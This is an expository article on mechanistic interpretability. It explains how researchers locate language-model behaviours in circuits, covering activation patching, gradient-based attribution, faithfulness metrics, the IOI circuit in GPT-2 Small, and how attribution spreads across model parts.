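# Limits of locating a language model's behaviour in a small circuit

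## What it means to locate a behaviour in a circuit

Research in mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computations inside it. Much of it concerns language models, which take a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. Researchers often pick one narrow behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and search the network for a small part that produces it. They call that part a circuit and report it as "the circuit for" the behaviour. This phrase can refer to several claims, which need different experiments to support them.

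### The transformer as a computation graph

These models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information between tokens by assigning weights to the tokens so far and copying over a weighted mix of what their vectors hold. When a head gives a token a high weight, researchers say it attends to that token. An MLP block processes each token's vector separately.

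Heads and MLP blocks never overwrite the vector; they add to it. For token $i$, the vector after layer $l$ is

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $a_i^l$ is the combined output of the layer's heads and $f_i^l$ the output of its MLP block. This running sum is the residual stream. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, follow a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues in treating it as a shared channel from which every part reads and to which it adds. After the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into one score, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

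Each attention head and MLP block adds its output to a running sum that all later components read. A head in layer 2 can therefore affect layer 11 directly, as well as through the layers in between. Researchers draw these connections as a computation graph. The nodes are usually the heads and MLP blocks, and an edge joins two nodes wherever the output of one reaches the input of the other. GPT-2 Small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that is often used in circuit research, has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it. The number is so large because every node connects to all later ones and each head has three separate inputs: the query and the key, which together determine where it attends, and the value, which determines what it copies.

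Researchers choose how finely to divide the model's computational graph. Some split each node by token position, and some use single neurons as nodes. Others use features, which are directions in the model's activations that an auxiliary network has learned and that the researchers treat as units of meaning. At any of these levels of detail, a circuit is a small subgraph that leads from the input to the logits.

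### One prompt through the workflow

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure that most circuit studies follow. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure of success, then decide how finely to divide the model into a graph. They repeatedly intervene on parts of the graph until only those needed for the behaviour remain.

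The interventions require a second, contrasting prompt, which resembles the first but lacks whatever makes "Mary" the answer. One way to build it is to change the second "John" to "Sally", which leaves Mary and John about equally likely. Another is to change it to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. A third is to put three unrelated names in the three slots, so that no name is repeated. These contrasts remove different information, so a search using one can find parts that a search using another would miss. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB* that the contrasting prompt largely defines the task.

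The researcher must also choose an output measure. For IOI it is nearly always the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Probability can jump suddenly after a modest change in logits, and accuracy records each answer only as right or wrong. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends continuous measures that are linear in the logits for exploratory work, because the researcher is then trying to measure partial contributions from many components. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) adds that using probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

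After choosing the prompts and the measure, the researcher can use activation patching, which takes three runs of the model in Zhang and Nanda's version. The first run processes the original prompt and stores all activations. The second processes the contrasting prompt. The third processes the contrasting prompt again, but with one part's activation replaced by its stored value from the first run. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the original prompt and −3.5 on the contrasting one, and restoring a single head raises it to −1.4. Restoring the head then recovers 2.1 of the 7 points between the first two runs, so the patching effect is 0.3.

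Many studies instead overwrite a part's activation on the original prompt with its value from the contrasting prompt. This is one form of ablation, which means removing a part's contribution. Other forms set the activation to zero or to its average over many prompts. Setting it to zero is the crudest form because later parts may depend on a typical non-zero value and fail without it, even when the ablated part carried no relevant information.

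The researcher repeats the intervention for every node or edge, averages the effects over many prompt pairs, ranks the parts, and keeps either a fixed number of the top parts or all those whose effect exceeds a minimum. Conmy and colleagues automated a more careful version, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output. It removes one edge at a time and leaves the edge out if removing it increases the difference between the model's output distribution and the original by less than a chosen threshold. On a task where GPT-2 Small must complete a year so that it is later than one given earlier in the prompt, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

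Finally, the researcher tests the remaining circuit by running the original prompt with the circuit's edges intact and every other edge set to its value from the contrasting prompt. The circuit passes if the model still gives "Mary" the higher logit by about the usual margin.

Each of these choices can change the answer, even for the same model and behaviour. Zhang and Nanda searched GPT-2 Small for the IOI heads that an earlier study had reported. They measured each head's effect in probability and counted the head as detected when its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. When they swapped a name in the prompt, they detected one of the three heads that copy the answer and neither of the two that spot repeated names. When they added random noise to the second "John" instead, they detected none of the copying heads and one of the heads that spot repeated names.

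### The IOI circuit of 2022

That earlier study, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), is the field's standard example. Wang, Variengien and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, set out to explain how GPT-2 Small performs IOI from input to output. Across 100,000 prompts, the model's average logit difference was 3.56, and it ranked the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

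They proposed that the model follows a simple algorithm: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. Different classes of heads perform the steps. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend back to the first "John" and register the repetition. At the end of the prompt, S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John" and alter the queries of the Name Mover Heads so that they attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

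Wang and colleagues found the heads by path patching, a variant of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes to chosen later parts of the model. They traced backwards from the logits and found three heads in the late layers with a strong positive effect on the logit difference and two with a strong negative effect. To check that the three positive heads copy names, they calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This test is better evidence than a high rank in a list of effects because it examines what the head does.

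The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including backup heads that copy the name only when the Name Movers are ablated. The paper gives the circuit's size as 1.1% of the model, counting each head at each token position separately. The 26 heads make up 18% of the model's 144 heads.

Wang and colleagues set every attention head outside the circuit to its average over three-name prompts, but left all MLP blocks running. The logit difference fell by 0.46, which left 87% of the full model's performance. Removing any single MLP block other than the first did little harm, but removing all the blocks after the first made the model unable to perform the task. The circuit therefore describes only the attention heads' part in the task, and assumes working MLP blocks.

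They also tested whether removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model would affect both similarly. The results stayed close when they removed randomly chosen sets or whole classes of heads. When they searched for the sets that would make the results differ most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and reported that the circuit fails this test.

The explanation led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, it should make more errors when the prompt also repeats "Mary". Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model ranked the wrong name first from 0.7% to 23.4%, while the rate was 0.4% with an added sentence about John. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such prompts without the circuit, given enough effort.

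### Gradients in place of patching

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every edge and every prompt pair. That is slow with 32,491 edges and infeasible for models with thousands of heads. Most recent circuit studies therefore estimate the effects from gradients.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended an earlier proposal by Neel Nanda to the edges of the graph. Take an edge from node $u$ to node $v$. Let $z_u$ be the output of $u$ on the original prompt, $z'_u$ its output on the contrasting prompt, and $m$ the output measure. The attribution score of the edge is

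$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v\, m$$

The first factor is the change that patching would make to the activation. The second is the gradient, the rate at which $m$ changes with the input of $v$, computed on the original prompt. Their product is the change in $m$ that patching would cause if that rate stayed constant over the whole change in activation. Two forward runs supply both sets of activations and one backward run supplies the gradients for every edge, so the number of runs no longer grows with the number of edges. This method is called edge attribution patching (EAP).

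The rate seldom stays constant over the whole change. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores matched exact patching effects only weakly (R² = 0.27) and overstated them by roughly a factor of two. EAP still recovered circuits that researchers had previously found by hand about as well as ACDC or better, with far less computation. This suggests that the ranking can be useful even when the individual scores are inaccurate, so an attribution score in a circuit paper is not necessarily a good estimate of the size of an effect.

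Edge attribution patching (EAP) fails more seriously where the gradient is zero. Suppose an activation is a single number, 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one, and the measure equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. Patching the activation from 2 to 0 lowers the measure by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

Hanna and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts, an idea they took from a method called integrated gradients. If $x$ and $x'$ are the token embeddings (the initial vectors) of the original and contrasting prompts, the EAP-IG score is

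$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_v\, m\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{n}(x - x')\right)$$

They used $n = 5$. In the example, if the activation changes linearly with the blend of prompts, the five points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so its average is 0.4. Multiplying this by the activation difference of −2 gives −0.8, close to the true change of −1. This takes about five times as much computation as EAP.

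Both methods score each edge as if it were the only one to change. A circuit test ablates thousands of edges at once, and their combined effect may not equal the sum of their individual effects. Exact patching of single edges has the same weakness.

### Measuring faithfulness

Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when only the circuit is intact. In the form that most recent studies use,

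$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the output measure for the full model, $m(C)$ the measure with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ the measure with everything ablated.

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the fully ablated model −0.5, and the circuit 2.9. Then the circuit's faithfulness is $f = (2.9 + 0.5)/(3.5 + 0.5) = 0.85$. Faithfulness can also be above 1 or below 0. Full models contain parts that reduce the logit difference, such as the two negative heads in the IOI study. A circuit that omits such parts may reach a logit difference of 4.3, which gives a faithfulness of 1.2. Conversely, a circuit might keep parts that favour the wrong name but omit those that correct for them. If its logit difference is −1.1, its faithfulness is −0.15. A score above 1 doesn't indicate an especially good explanation,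 because the circuit's behaviour still differs from the model's, as it does at 0.8.

The score also depends on the baseline. With a contrasting prompt that reverses the answer, the fully ablated model may have a logit difference of −3.5. A circuit that favours neither name, with a logit difference of zero, then scores 0.5. Scores from studies that use different contrasts are therefore not comparable. The 87% in the 2022 study is also a different quantity, because Wang and colleagues calculated it without subtracting any baseline.

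Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to standardise such comparisons. Its circuit track fixes the tasks, the contrasting prompts and the measure, and evaluates circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. One score is the area between the resulting faithfulness curve and the line at 1, so 0 is perfect and overshooting the line is as bad as falling short. A separate score, the plain area under the curve, is higher for methods that find helpful parts.

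For IOI in GPT-2 Small, randomly chosen circuits score 0.75 on the distance measure, where lower is better, while EAP-IG scores 0.03 and exact patching 0.02. For the same task in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 0.5B, exact patching scores 0.49, far worse than the 0.02 of its own approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because they had to run exact patching on too few prompts and because the method scores edges one at a time. EAP-IG performed best on average across the benchmark.

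These low numbers are weak evidence about small circuits, which are the ones researchers interpret. Circuits with up to 5% of the edges take up only 5% of the axis, so a method whose circuits reached a faithfulness of just 0.6 over that stretch, and matched the model everywhere beyond it, would score only 0.02 worse than a perfect method. Hanna and colleagues tested circuits of up to a few per cent of the edges on IOI and found that EAP-IG circuits levelled off near 0.6, while circuits from exact patching passed 0.8. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a larger gap. In models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy, against 79–99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. ACDC chose the sizes, which favours it, but the gap is large enough to leave some doubt about whether the benchmark's winner is also the best method for finding very sparse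 circuits.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants to a competition on the benchmark improved on its baselines by combining several rankings and by filtering out components with unstable effects. Both methods work by reducing noise, which suggests that a single ranking is fairly noisy.

Researchers now use this workflow on models much larger than GPT-2 Small. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) applied it to models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to study anchoring, a reasoning bias in which an irrelevant number shifts a later estimate towards it. They followed much the same steps as in the IOI example: they built matched prompts with and without the number, measured the logit difference between the correct answer and the biased one, scored edges with EAP-IG, kept a top fraction of them, and plotted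 a faithfulness curve.

### What "the circuit for X" asserts

A claim to have found the circuit for a behaviour X can mean any of the following, and readers often take it to mean all of them.

1. The parts matter: ablate them and X suffers. Researchers call this necessity.
2. The parts suffice: ablate everything else and X survives. Faithfulness measures this sufficiency, on the prompts and with the form of ablation that the researcher chose.
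3. No other set of parts would do as well. The word "the" implies it, but a high faithfulness score does not, and Hanna and colleagues note that many circuits may reach the same score.
4. The parts serve X in particular. To find out, one has to ablate them and test other behaviours, a step that the standard workflow does not contain. Li and Subramani call the property specificity.
5. The same parts produce X on other prompts and in other models.

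None of the first four guarantees the next. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and succeeds if either one does. Each circuit is sufficient but not necessary, and a researcher who finds one has no evidence of the other. A component can also be necessary without being specific to the task. Zhang and Nanda remark that the first MLP block of GPT-2 strongly affects the output whatever the task, so it will matter for IOI and for nearly any other task.

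Even within a single dataset, one circuit may not explain the model's behaviour on every prompt. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that averaging attribution scores over all prompts treats the prompts as instances of one computation. The procedure returns one circuit even if the model uses different computations for different prompts.

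Wang and colleagues measured sufficiency and found that each of their 26 heads contributes at least 1% of the logit difference once certain other heads are removed. They studied GPT-2 Small, using prompts built from 15 sentence templates. They compared their work to the study of model organisms in biology, where detailed knowledge of one species leads to discoveries that apply more widely. This comparison expresses a hope about the fifth claim, which they did not present as a finding.

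Safety researchers have practical reasons to want the stronger claims to hold. Wang and colleagues write that understanding a model's mechanisms could make it possible to predict how the model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, and to find and fix its errors. Such predictions need a circuit that stays the same when the prompts change. Disabling a harmful behaviour by removing its circuit requires that the model have no second route to the behaviour, and that the removed parts do little else. Much of the detailed work concerns small models, so its usefulness for larger ones depends heavily on whether they contain similar circuits. If they do not, each new model and task will take significant interpretive work of its own, as Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*.

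## How attribution is spread across a model

In the circuit workflow, researchers rank a model's parts by attribution score and keep those at the top. Most of the parts left out have tiny scores, but a model can have tens of thousands of these parts, and together their scores may add up to more than the circuit's. Whether this counts against the circuit depends on how researchers add up the scores and on what produces the small ones.

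### Three measures of concentration

Let $a_i$ be the attribution score of part $i$. The attribution mass is the sum of the absolute scores, $A = \sum_i |a_i|$. Number the parts so that $|a_1| \ge |a_2| \ge \dots$ and so on down the list. Three measures describe how concentrated the mass is:

- The top-$k$ share is the fraction of the mass that the $k$ largest scores hold, $S_k = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{i=1}^{k} |a_i|$.
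- $n_{90}$ is the smallest number of parts that together hold 90% of the mass.
- The effective number is $N_{\text{eff}} = \left(\sum_i |a_i|\right)^2 / \sum_i a_i^2$. If $m$ parts share the mass equally and all others score zero, it equals $m$.

Suppose a graph has 1,000 edges. Ten of them score 4 each, and the other 990 share 60 points equally, about 0.06 each, so the mass is 100. The squared scores add up to about 163.6, which gives an effective number of 10,000/163.6, or about 61. Reaching 90 points takes the ten large edges and 825 of the small ones, so $n_{90}$ is 835. One researcher could correctly report that 1% of the edges hold 40% of the attribution, and another that it takes 84% of the edges to account for 90% of it, leaving readers with opposite impressions of how concentrated the attribution is.

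The measures also respond differently when researchers divide the model more finely. If they split each of the 990 small edges into ten equal pieces, the ten large edges still hold 40% of the mass and the effective number rises only from 61 to 62, but $n_{90}$ rises from 835 to 8,260. Squaring makes small scores almost vanish, so the effective number mostly describes the largest parts, while $n_{90}$ is very sensitive to the tail. Papers should therefore report both.

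### When scores cancel

Attribution mass ignores signs. Suppose a positive score means that a part pushes the output towards the answer, and a negative score means that it pushes the output away. If ten parts score +1 each, 1,000 score +0.05 each and another 1,000 score −0.05 each, the small scores cancel and the net effect of all 2,010 parts is 10. Nine of the parts scoring +1 account for 90% of that net effect, but it takes 890 parts to reach 90% of the total positive score and 1,790 to reach 90% of the attribution mass.

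Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured gaps of this kind in real models. Most of the detailed work in this single-author preprint concerns one model that Oskin trained using the GPT-2 Small architecture. Oskin divides this model into 46,080 parts: every neuron in the MLP blocks and each of the 64 channels in each attention head's output. Each part's score is its direct contribution to the logit of the predicted token. These contributions add up exactly, so the scores contain no gradient approximation. The median counts below are over 115 predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.3.

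| Total used as the denominator | Parts needed for 90% | Share of all parts |
|---|---|---|
| Net of positive and negative scores | 53 | 0.1% |
| Positive scores only | 11,974 | 26% |
| Absolute scores | 23,971 | 52% |

In this model, the negative scores add up to about twenty times the net. Across the 18 models Oskin examined, the median ratio was seven. The absolute count, $n_{90}$ as defined above, ranged from about three thousand to two hundred thousand parts.

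Oskin argues that the absolute count is the wrong measure of what a prediction depends on, because most of the cancelling mass has little to do with the particular token. There is some good evidence for this. In six models, the second-ranked token had 94–99% as much positive mass as the top token. An amount that differs so little between the two can't explain much about why one ranked above the other. Oskin also found that a linear map that is the same for every prompt accounts for 74% of what a typical layer adds to the residual stream. This suggests that much of each layer's work is routine, though it doesn't establish that the routine work is what cancels at the logit.

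The net count also has a weakness, because 90% of the net can be a small fraction of the total attribution. If the negative scores add up to twenty times the net, the positive ones must add up to twenty-one times the net. The 53 parts that reach 90% of the net therefore hold only about 4% of the positive mass and 2% of the absolute mass. If the count did not stop, the running total would pass the net early in the ranking and keep climbing for thousands more parts. This is probably also why the count depends so little on the threshold. In five of Oskin's models, raising the threshold from 90% to 99% increased the number of parts by at most a quarter.

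Even random numbers can give a small net count. If 46,080 scores drawn from a bell curve centred on zero have a sum one standard deviation above its expected value of zero, the largest 60 or so reach 90% of that sum, while the absolute count is about 65% of the list. These figures are not far from the trained model's 53 parts and 52%, although the random negative scores differ in adding up to about 86 times the net. A small net count is therefore weak evidence of a small mechanism until someone intervenes on the parts, as Oskin went on to do.

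The output measure also affects how much cancels. A part that raises the logits of all names equally contributes to the logit of "Mary" but not to the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John". Counts for a single logit, like Oskin's, therefore don't apply to studies that use the logit difference. Cancellation also depends on whether the researcher averages over prompts before or after taking absolute values. A part that scores +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest gets an overall score of 0 if the researcher averages first, and 1 if the researcher takes absolute values first.

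### Where the small scores come from

Some small attributions are real. Many parts of a model may each push the output slightly in the right direction, with none of them decisive. Oskin compared what each contributing part writes with the direction in the residual stream that would favour the predicted token. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for unrelated directions, was only about 0.07 for a typical part and 0.16 for the strongest. Adding the parts together in order of contribution raised the similarity to 0.45. Parts of this kind tend to promote a group of related tokens, such as forms of "have", and their sum determines which token scores highest. An accurate attribution for such a model would include many small entries.

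A long tail of small attributions can also arise because one concept is represented across many neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes superposition, the hypothesis that models represent more concepts than they have neurons and must therefore spread each concept across many of them. Under this hypothesis, single neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated concepts. A feature is then a direction involving many neurons, and scoring the neurons separately divides its attribution among them.

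The effect on the measures is easy to work out. Let a feature have strength $s$ and direction $d$, with entries $d_1, \dots, d_m$ for the $m$ neurons it runs across, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the output measure with respect to neuron $i$. Taking the baseline as zero, the feature's score is

$$a_{\text{feature}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} s\, d_i\, g_i$$

and the terms of the sum are the scores of the neurons. If a feature with a score of 5 runs evenly across 100 neurons, each neuron scores 0.05. The effective number is 1 when the researcher counts features and 100 when the researcher counts neurons, although nothing about the model has changed. The neurons' scores may also have mixed signs, in which case their absolute values add up to more than 5. In general, splitting a part into smaller ones whose scores sum to the original can leave the attribution mass unchanged or increase it, but can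 never reduce it. Papers that use different units therefore divide by different totals.

The choice of units affects attribution even without superposition. Counting each attention head as one part instead of 64 channels lowers Oskin's net count from 53 parts to 24 and raises the share of the prediction credited to attention from 27% to 45%.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report a much larger effect from the choice of which MLP values to treat as neurons. An MLP block first computes neuron activations, then multiplies them by a matrix to get the vector it adds to the residual stream. Earlier studies of "neurons" had often used the entries of that output vector, but Arora and colleagues used the activations before the multiplication. They tested both on subject-verb agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, where the model must continue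 "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They ranked the units on 300 pairs of prompts for each of four sentence types, and measured faithfulness on 40 further pairs. At similar faithfulness, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries.

Their explanation is that the MLP block applies its nonlinear function to each activation separately, so a single activation can have its own role. The block does not apply a function to each entry of its output vector in this way, and a computation that is compact in one set of coordinates can look diffuse in the other. Widespread attribution in MLP outputs is therefore very weak evidence that the underlying computation is spread out.

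The same experiments bear on whether superposition prevents small circuits of neurons. Researchers often respond to superposition by training a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. In these experiments, neurons did as well as sparse autoencoder features, and with the best scoring method, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness. This is significant evidence against the common assumption that neurons are too tangled to form small circuits. However, the experiments covered only a narrow grammatical choice in templated sentences, and they ablated only MLP neurons, so attention ran as normal. A small circuit also need not hold much of the attribution mass, since 200 neurons can be enough to preserve the choice between "is" and "are" while thousands of others keep small scores.

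### Errors in the scores themselves

Another part of the tail comes from errors in the gradient estimates. In the earlier graph with ten large edges and 990 small ones, the absolute scores would be the same if the small edges had no effect and the estimate for each were wrong by 0.06, sometimes upwards and sometimes downwards. These errors would partly cancel in a signed sum, but each one adds to a sum of absolute values.

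Errors can be much larger than this. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared gradient estimates with exact activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had almost no correlation with the exact effects (0.006). Their own method, relevance patching (RelP), reached 0.956 with the same number of runs. RelP changes how the gradient passes backwards through the model. For example, it treats attention weights and the scaling factors of the normalisation steps as constants, which makes these operations linear in the backward pass and avoids much of the noise they would otherwise introduce.

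The study of subject-verb agreement comes closer to showing that better scores are more concentrated, which a high correlation with exact patching doesn't show. When Arora and colleagues scored neurons using integrated gradients with ten backward passes, they needed somewhat larger circuits than with autoencoder features. The difference disappeared when they switched to RelP. The model, prompts and neurons were the same, so the extra neurons in the earlier circuits came from the scoring method.

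A newer method suggests that scoring matters for larger circuits as well. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn the scores by training instead of estimating each part's effect separately. Every training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a circuit size $k$ at random.
2. Convert each part's current score $s_i$ into a weight between 0 and 1, $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function and the constant $c_k$ makes the weights add up to $k$.
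3. Run the model with each part's output replaced by a blend: a fraction $\alpha_i$ of its normal output, and a fraction $1 - \alpha_i$ of its value on the contrasting prompt.
4. Adjust the scores so that the original answer stays further ahead of the alternative.

The circuit size $k$ changes from step to step, so one ranking has to work for circuits of every size. Training also changes many parts at once, as a circuit test does.

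The method took first place on MIB's public leaderboard, with an average area under the faithfulness curve of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Its circuits must therefore produce a logit difference several times larger than the full model's, probably because the learned ranking puts the parts that push towards the wrong answer last. If so, the result is further evidence of cancellation, because much of the attribution mass in these models works against the correct answer.

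Because the area depends mainly on large circuits, *Matryoshka Attribution* introduces another score, compactness, which records how often a circuit still prefers the right answer and gives small circuits much more weight. These are the averages on the benchmark's validation set when the parts are whole heads and MLP blocks:

| Scoring method | Compactness |
|---|---|
| Single gradient | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.29 |
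| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.48 |

When the parts were edges, Matryoshka attribution did worse than EAP-IG, scoring 0.83 against 0.93. Sampling small circuits more often during training improves its compactness but somewhat lowers its area score.

There is quite strong evidence that crude gradients make a behaviour look more spread out than it is. For IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the ranking from five-step gradients had an area score of 0.25, no better than a random order, and ten steps raised it to 1.37. Someone who stopped at five steps might have concluded that no small group of heads and blocks matters for the task. There is much weaker evidence that Matryoshka attribution finds small circuits that good gradient methods miss. Its large lead on the leaderboard comes from a score that mostly reflects large circuits and rewards leaving out opposing parts.

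### How attribution graphs handle the remainder

Ameisen and colleagues try to reduce the tail by changing the units, and they explicitly track what the new units fail to capture. They train a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that uses features to imitate a model's MLP blocks. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Training penalises both imitation errors and the use of many features at once. On a given prompt, only about a hundred features are active per token, out of dictionaries of 300,000 to 30 million.

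Replacing the MLP blocks with these features produces what the paper calls a replacement model, which is a fairly rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer model, the replacement built with the largest transcoder had the same top next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The original completes these prompts correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which makes the test harder than one using a random sample.

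To study one prompt, the researchers make the copy exact. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP output and its imitation, and add that difference back as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights with which heads attend to tokens) and the normalisation denominators at the values they took on that prompt. With these held constant, the influence of one feature on another is linear, and the researchers can calculate it exactly. The weight of the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

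$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total strength of all linear routes from it to the target. The input to a feature, before its activation threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the output logits.

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. It shows that something in the original model influenced a later feature or the output, but it can't show what that something was or what produced it, so a researcher tracing a path backwards has to stop there. Features may give a short list of meaningful nodes in place of a long list of neurons, but some of what the neurons did ends up in the error nodes. The paper's graph completeness score measures how serious this is. It is the fraction of incoming edge weight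 that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, with more influential targets counting for more. (In circuit studies such as the one on subject-verb agreement, "completeness" instead refers to what remains when the circuit itself is ablated.)

Even after the change of units, a graph for a short prompt can contain millions of edges. The researchers prune it by keeping the nodes and edges with the most direct or indirect influence on the output. Their default settings typically keep a tenth of the nodes and about 80% of the explained behaviour, which is a concentrated distribution by the standards of the worked example. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The published diagrams are simpler because the researchers also group similar features by hand.

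Because the method freezes attention, an attribution graph shows what information a head moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended to that token. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph gives the word "National" hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where heads attend. If they are right, an important cause can get a low score in such a graph, and its missing influence would not appear in the pruned tail or the error nodes either.

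The exact copy may also work differently from the original model, since it gives the same output on the prompt because the researchers added whatever was missing. They therefore change features in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. They report that the results were generally consistent qualitatively, with some deviations.

### What follows from a long tail or a high share

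A long tail is compatible with the claim that a few parts carry out a definite procedure. Suppose that effects add up in the example with 1,000 edges. If all the small edges push towards the answer, ablating them removes 60 of the 100 points and leaves the ten-edge circuit with a faithfulness of 0.4. If half of them push towards the answer and half away from it, their effects cancel and the same circuit has a faithfulness of 1. The attribution mass, the top-$k$ share, $n_{90}$ and the effective number are identical in both cases, so a researcher has to ablate the whole tail together to tell them apart.

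A model can also use many components to carry out a definite procedure. The rule proposed for IOI, which discards the repeated name and outputs the other, has only a few steps, but a model could implement each step across hundreds of neurons. The rule would then still correctly describe what the model does, even though attribution correctly showed that the computation was widely spread. The behaviour would be hard to remove by disabling a few neurons.

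A high share of attribution in the top parts also does not prove that they are the mechanism. The share may be high only because the units are coarse. Each MLP block in GPT-2 Small contains 3,072 neurons, so finding that one block holds much of the attribution reveals almost nothing about what happens inside it.

The share of credit a part receives can also depend on where it sits in the model. Oskin's scores count only what a part writes directly to the output, which favours late layers. An early part that works entirely by influencing later ones gets no direct credit, however much the prediction depends on it. The later half of the layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half, but removing the 16 highest-scoring parts from each half changed similar shares of predictions, 32% for the later half and 29% for the earlier. Gradient scores follow indirect routes, so this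 bias applies mainly to direct measures such as Oskin's.

Patching one part at a time can also miss parallel routes like those Wang and colleagues describe. If two heads both pass on the identity of the repeated name and either one is enough, both score zero. A later head that reads from them may then receive all of the attribution, which gives a top-1 share of 100% and leaves the parts that detected the repetition out of the ranking.

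High concentration can be a sign that a model is broken. Oskin trained eight copies of the main model that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the training data. Three failed to train properly. In the worst of these, which predicted text far less accurately than the five successful copies, a single part was enough to account for 90% of the net score, and removing it changed the prediction.

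## What keeping or removing a circuit shows

An attribution ranking only gives a candidate circuit. Researchers then test whether the circuit is sufficient and whether it is necessary for the behaviour, and a circuit can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

### Parallel paths and joint requirements

Suppose a behaviour depends only on two parts, A and B. If either part can produce the behaviour alone, the two are parallel paths and form an OR gate. If the behaviour needs both parts, they form an AND gate.

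| Intervention | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate A, keep B | Behaviour survives | Behaviour fails |
| Keep A, ablate B | Behaviour survives | Behaviour fails |
| Ablate both | Behaviour fails | Behaviour fails |
| Keep both | Behaviour survives | Behaviour survives |

A is sufficient but not necessary in the OR gate, so a researcher who only ablates A will conclude that it plays no role there. In the AND gate, A is necessary but not sufficient, so a researcher who keeps only A will wrongly conclude the same.

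The direction of patching matters for the same reason. Overwriting A on the original prompt has no effect in an OR gate, because B still works. Restoring A on the contrasting prompt has no effect in an AND gate, because B is still missing. A search that patches in only one direction can therefore miss the parts of one type of gate.

Automated pruning can also miss part of a mechanism. ACDC deletes edges one at a time. In an OR gate, where either input A or input B is enough to produce the output, it can delete the path through A because B compensates, and must then keep the path through B. The resulting circuit is sufficient but contains only half of the mechanism, and the order in which ACDC visits the edges determines which half. A model may also use several sufficient circuits in normal operation.

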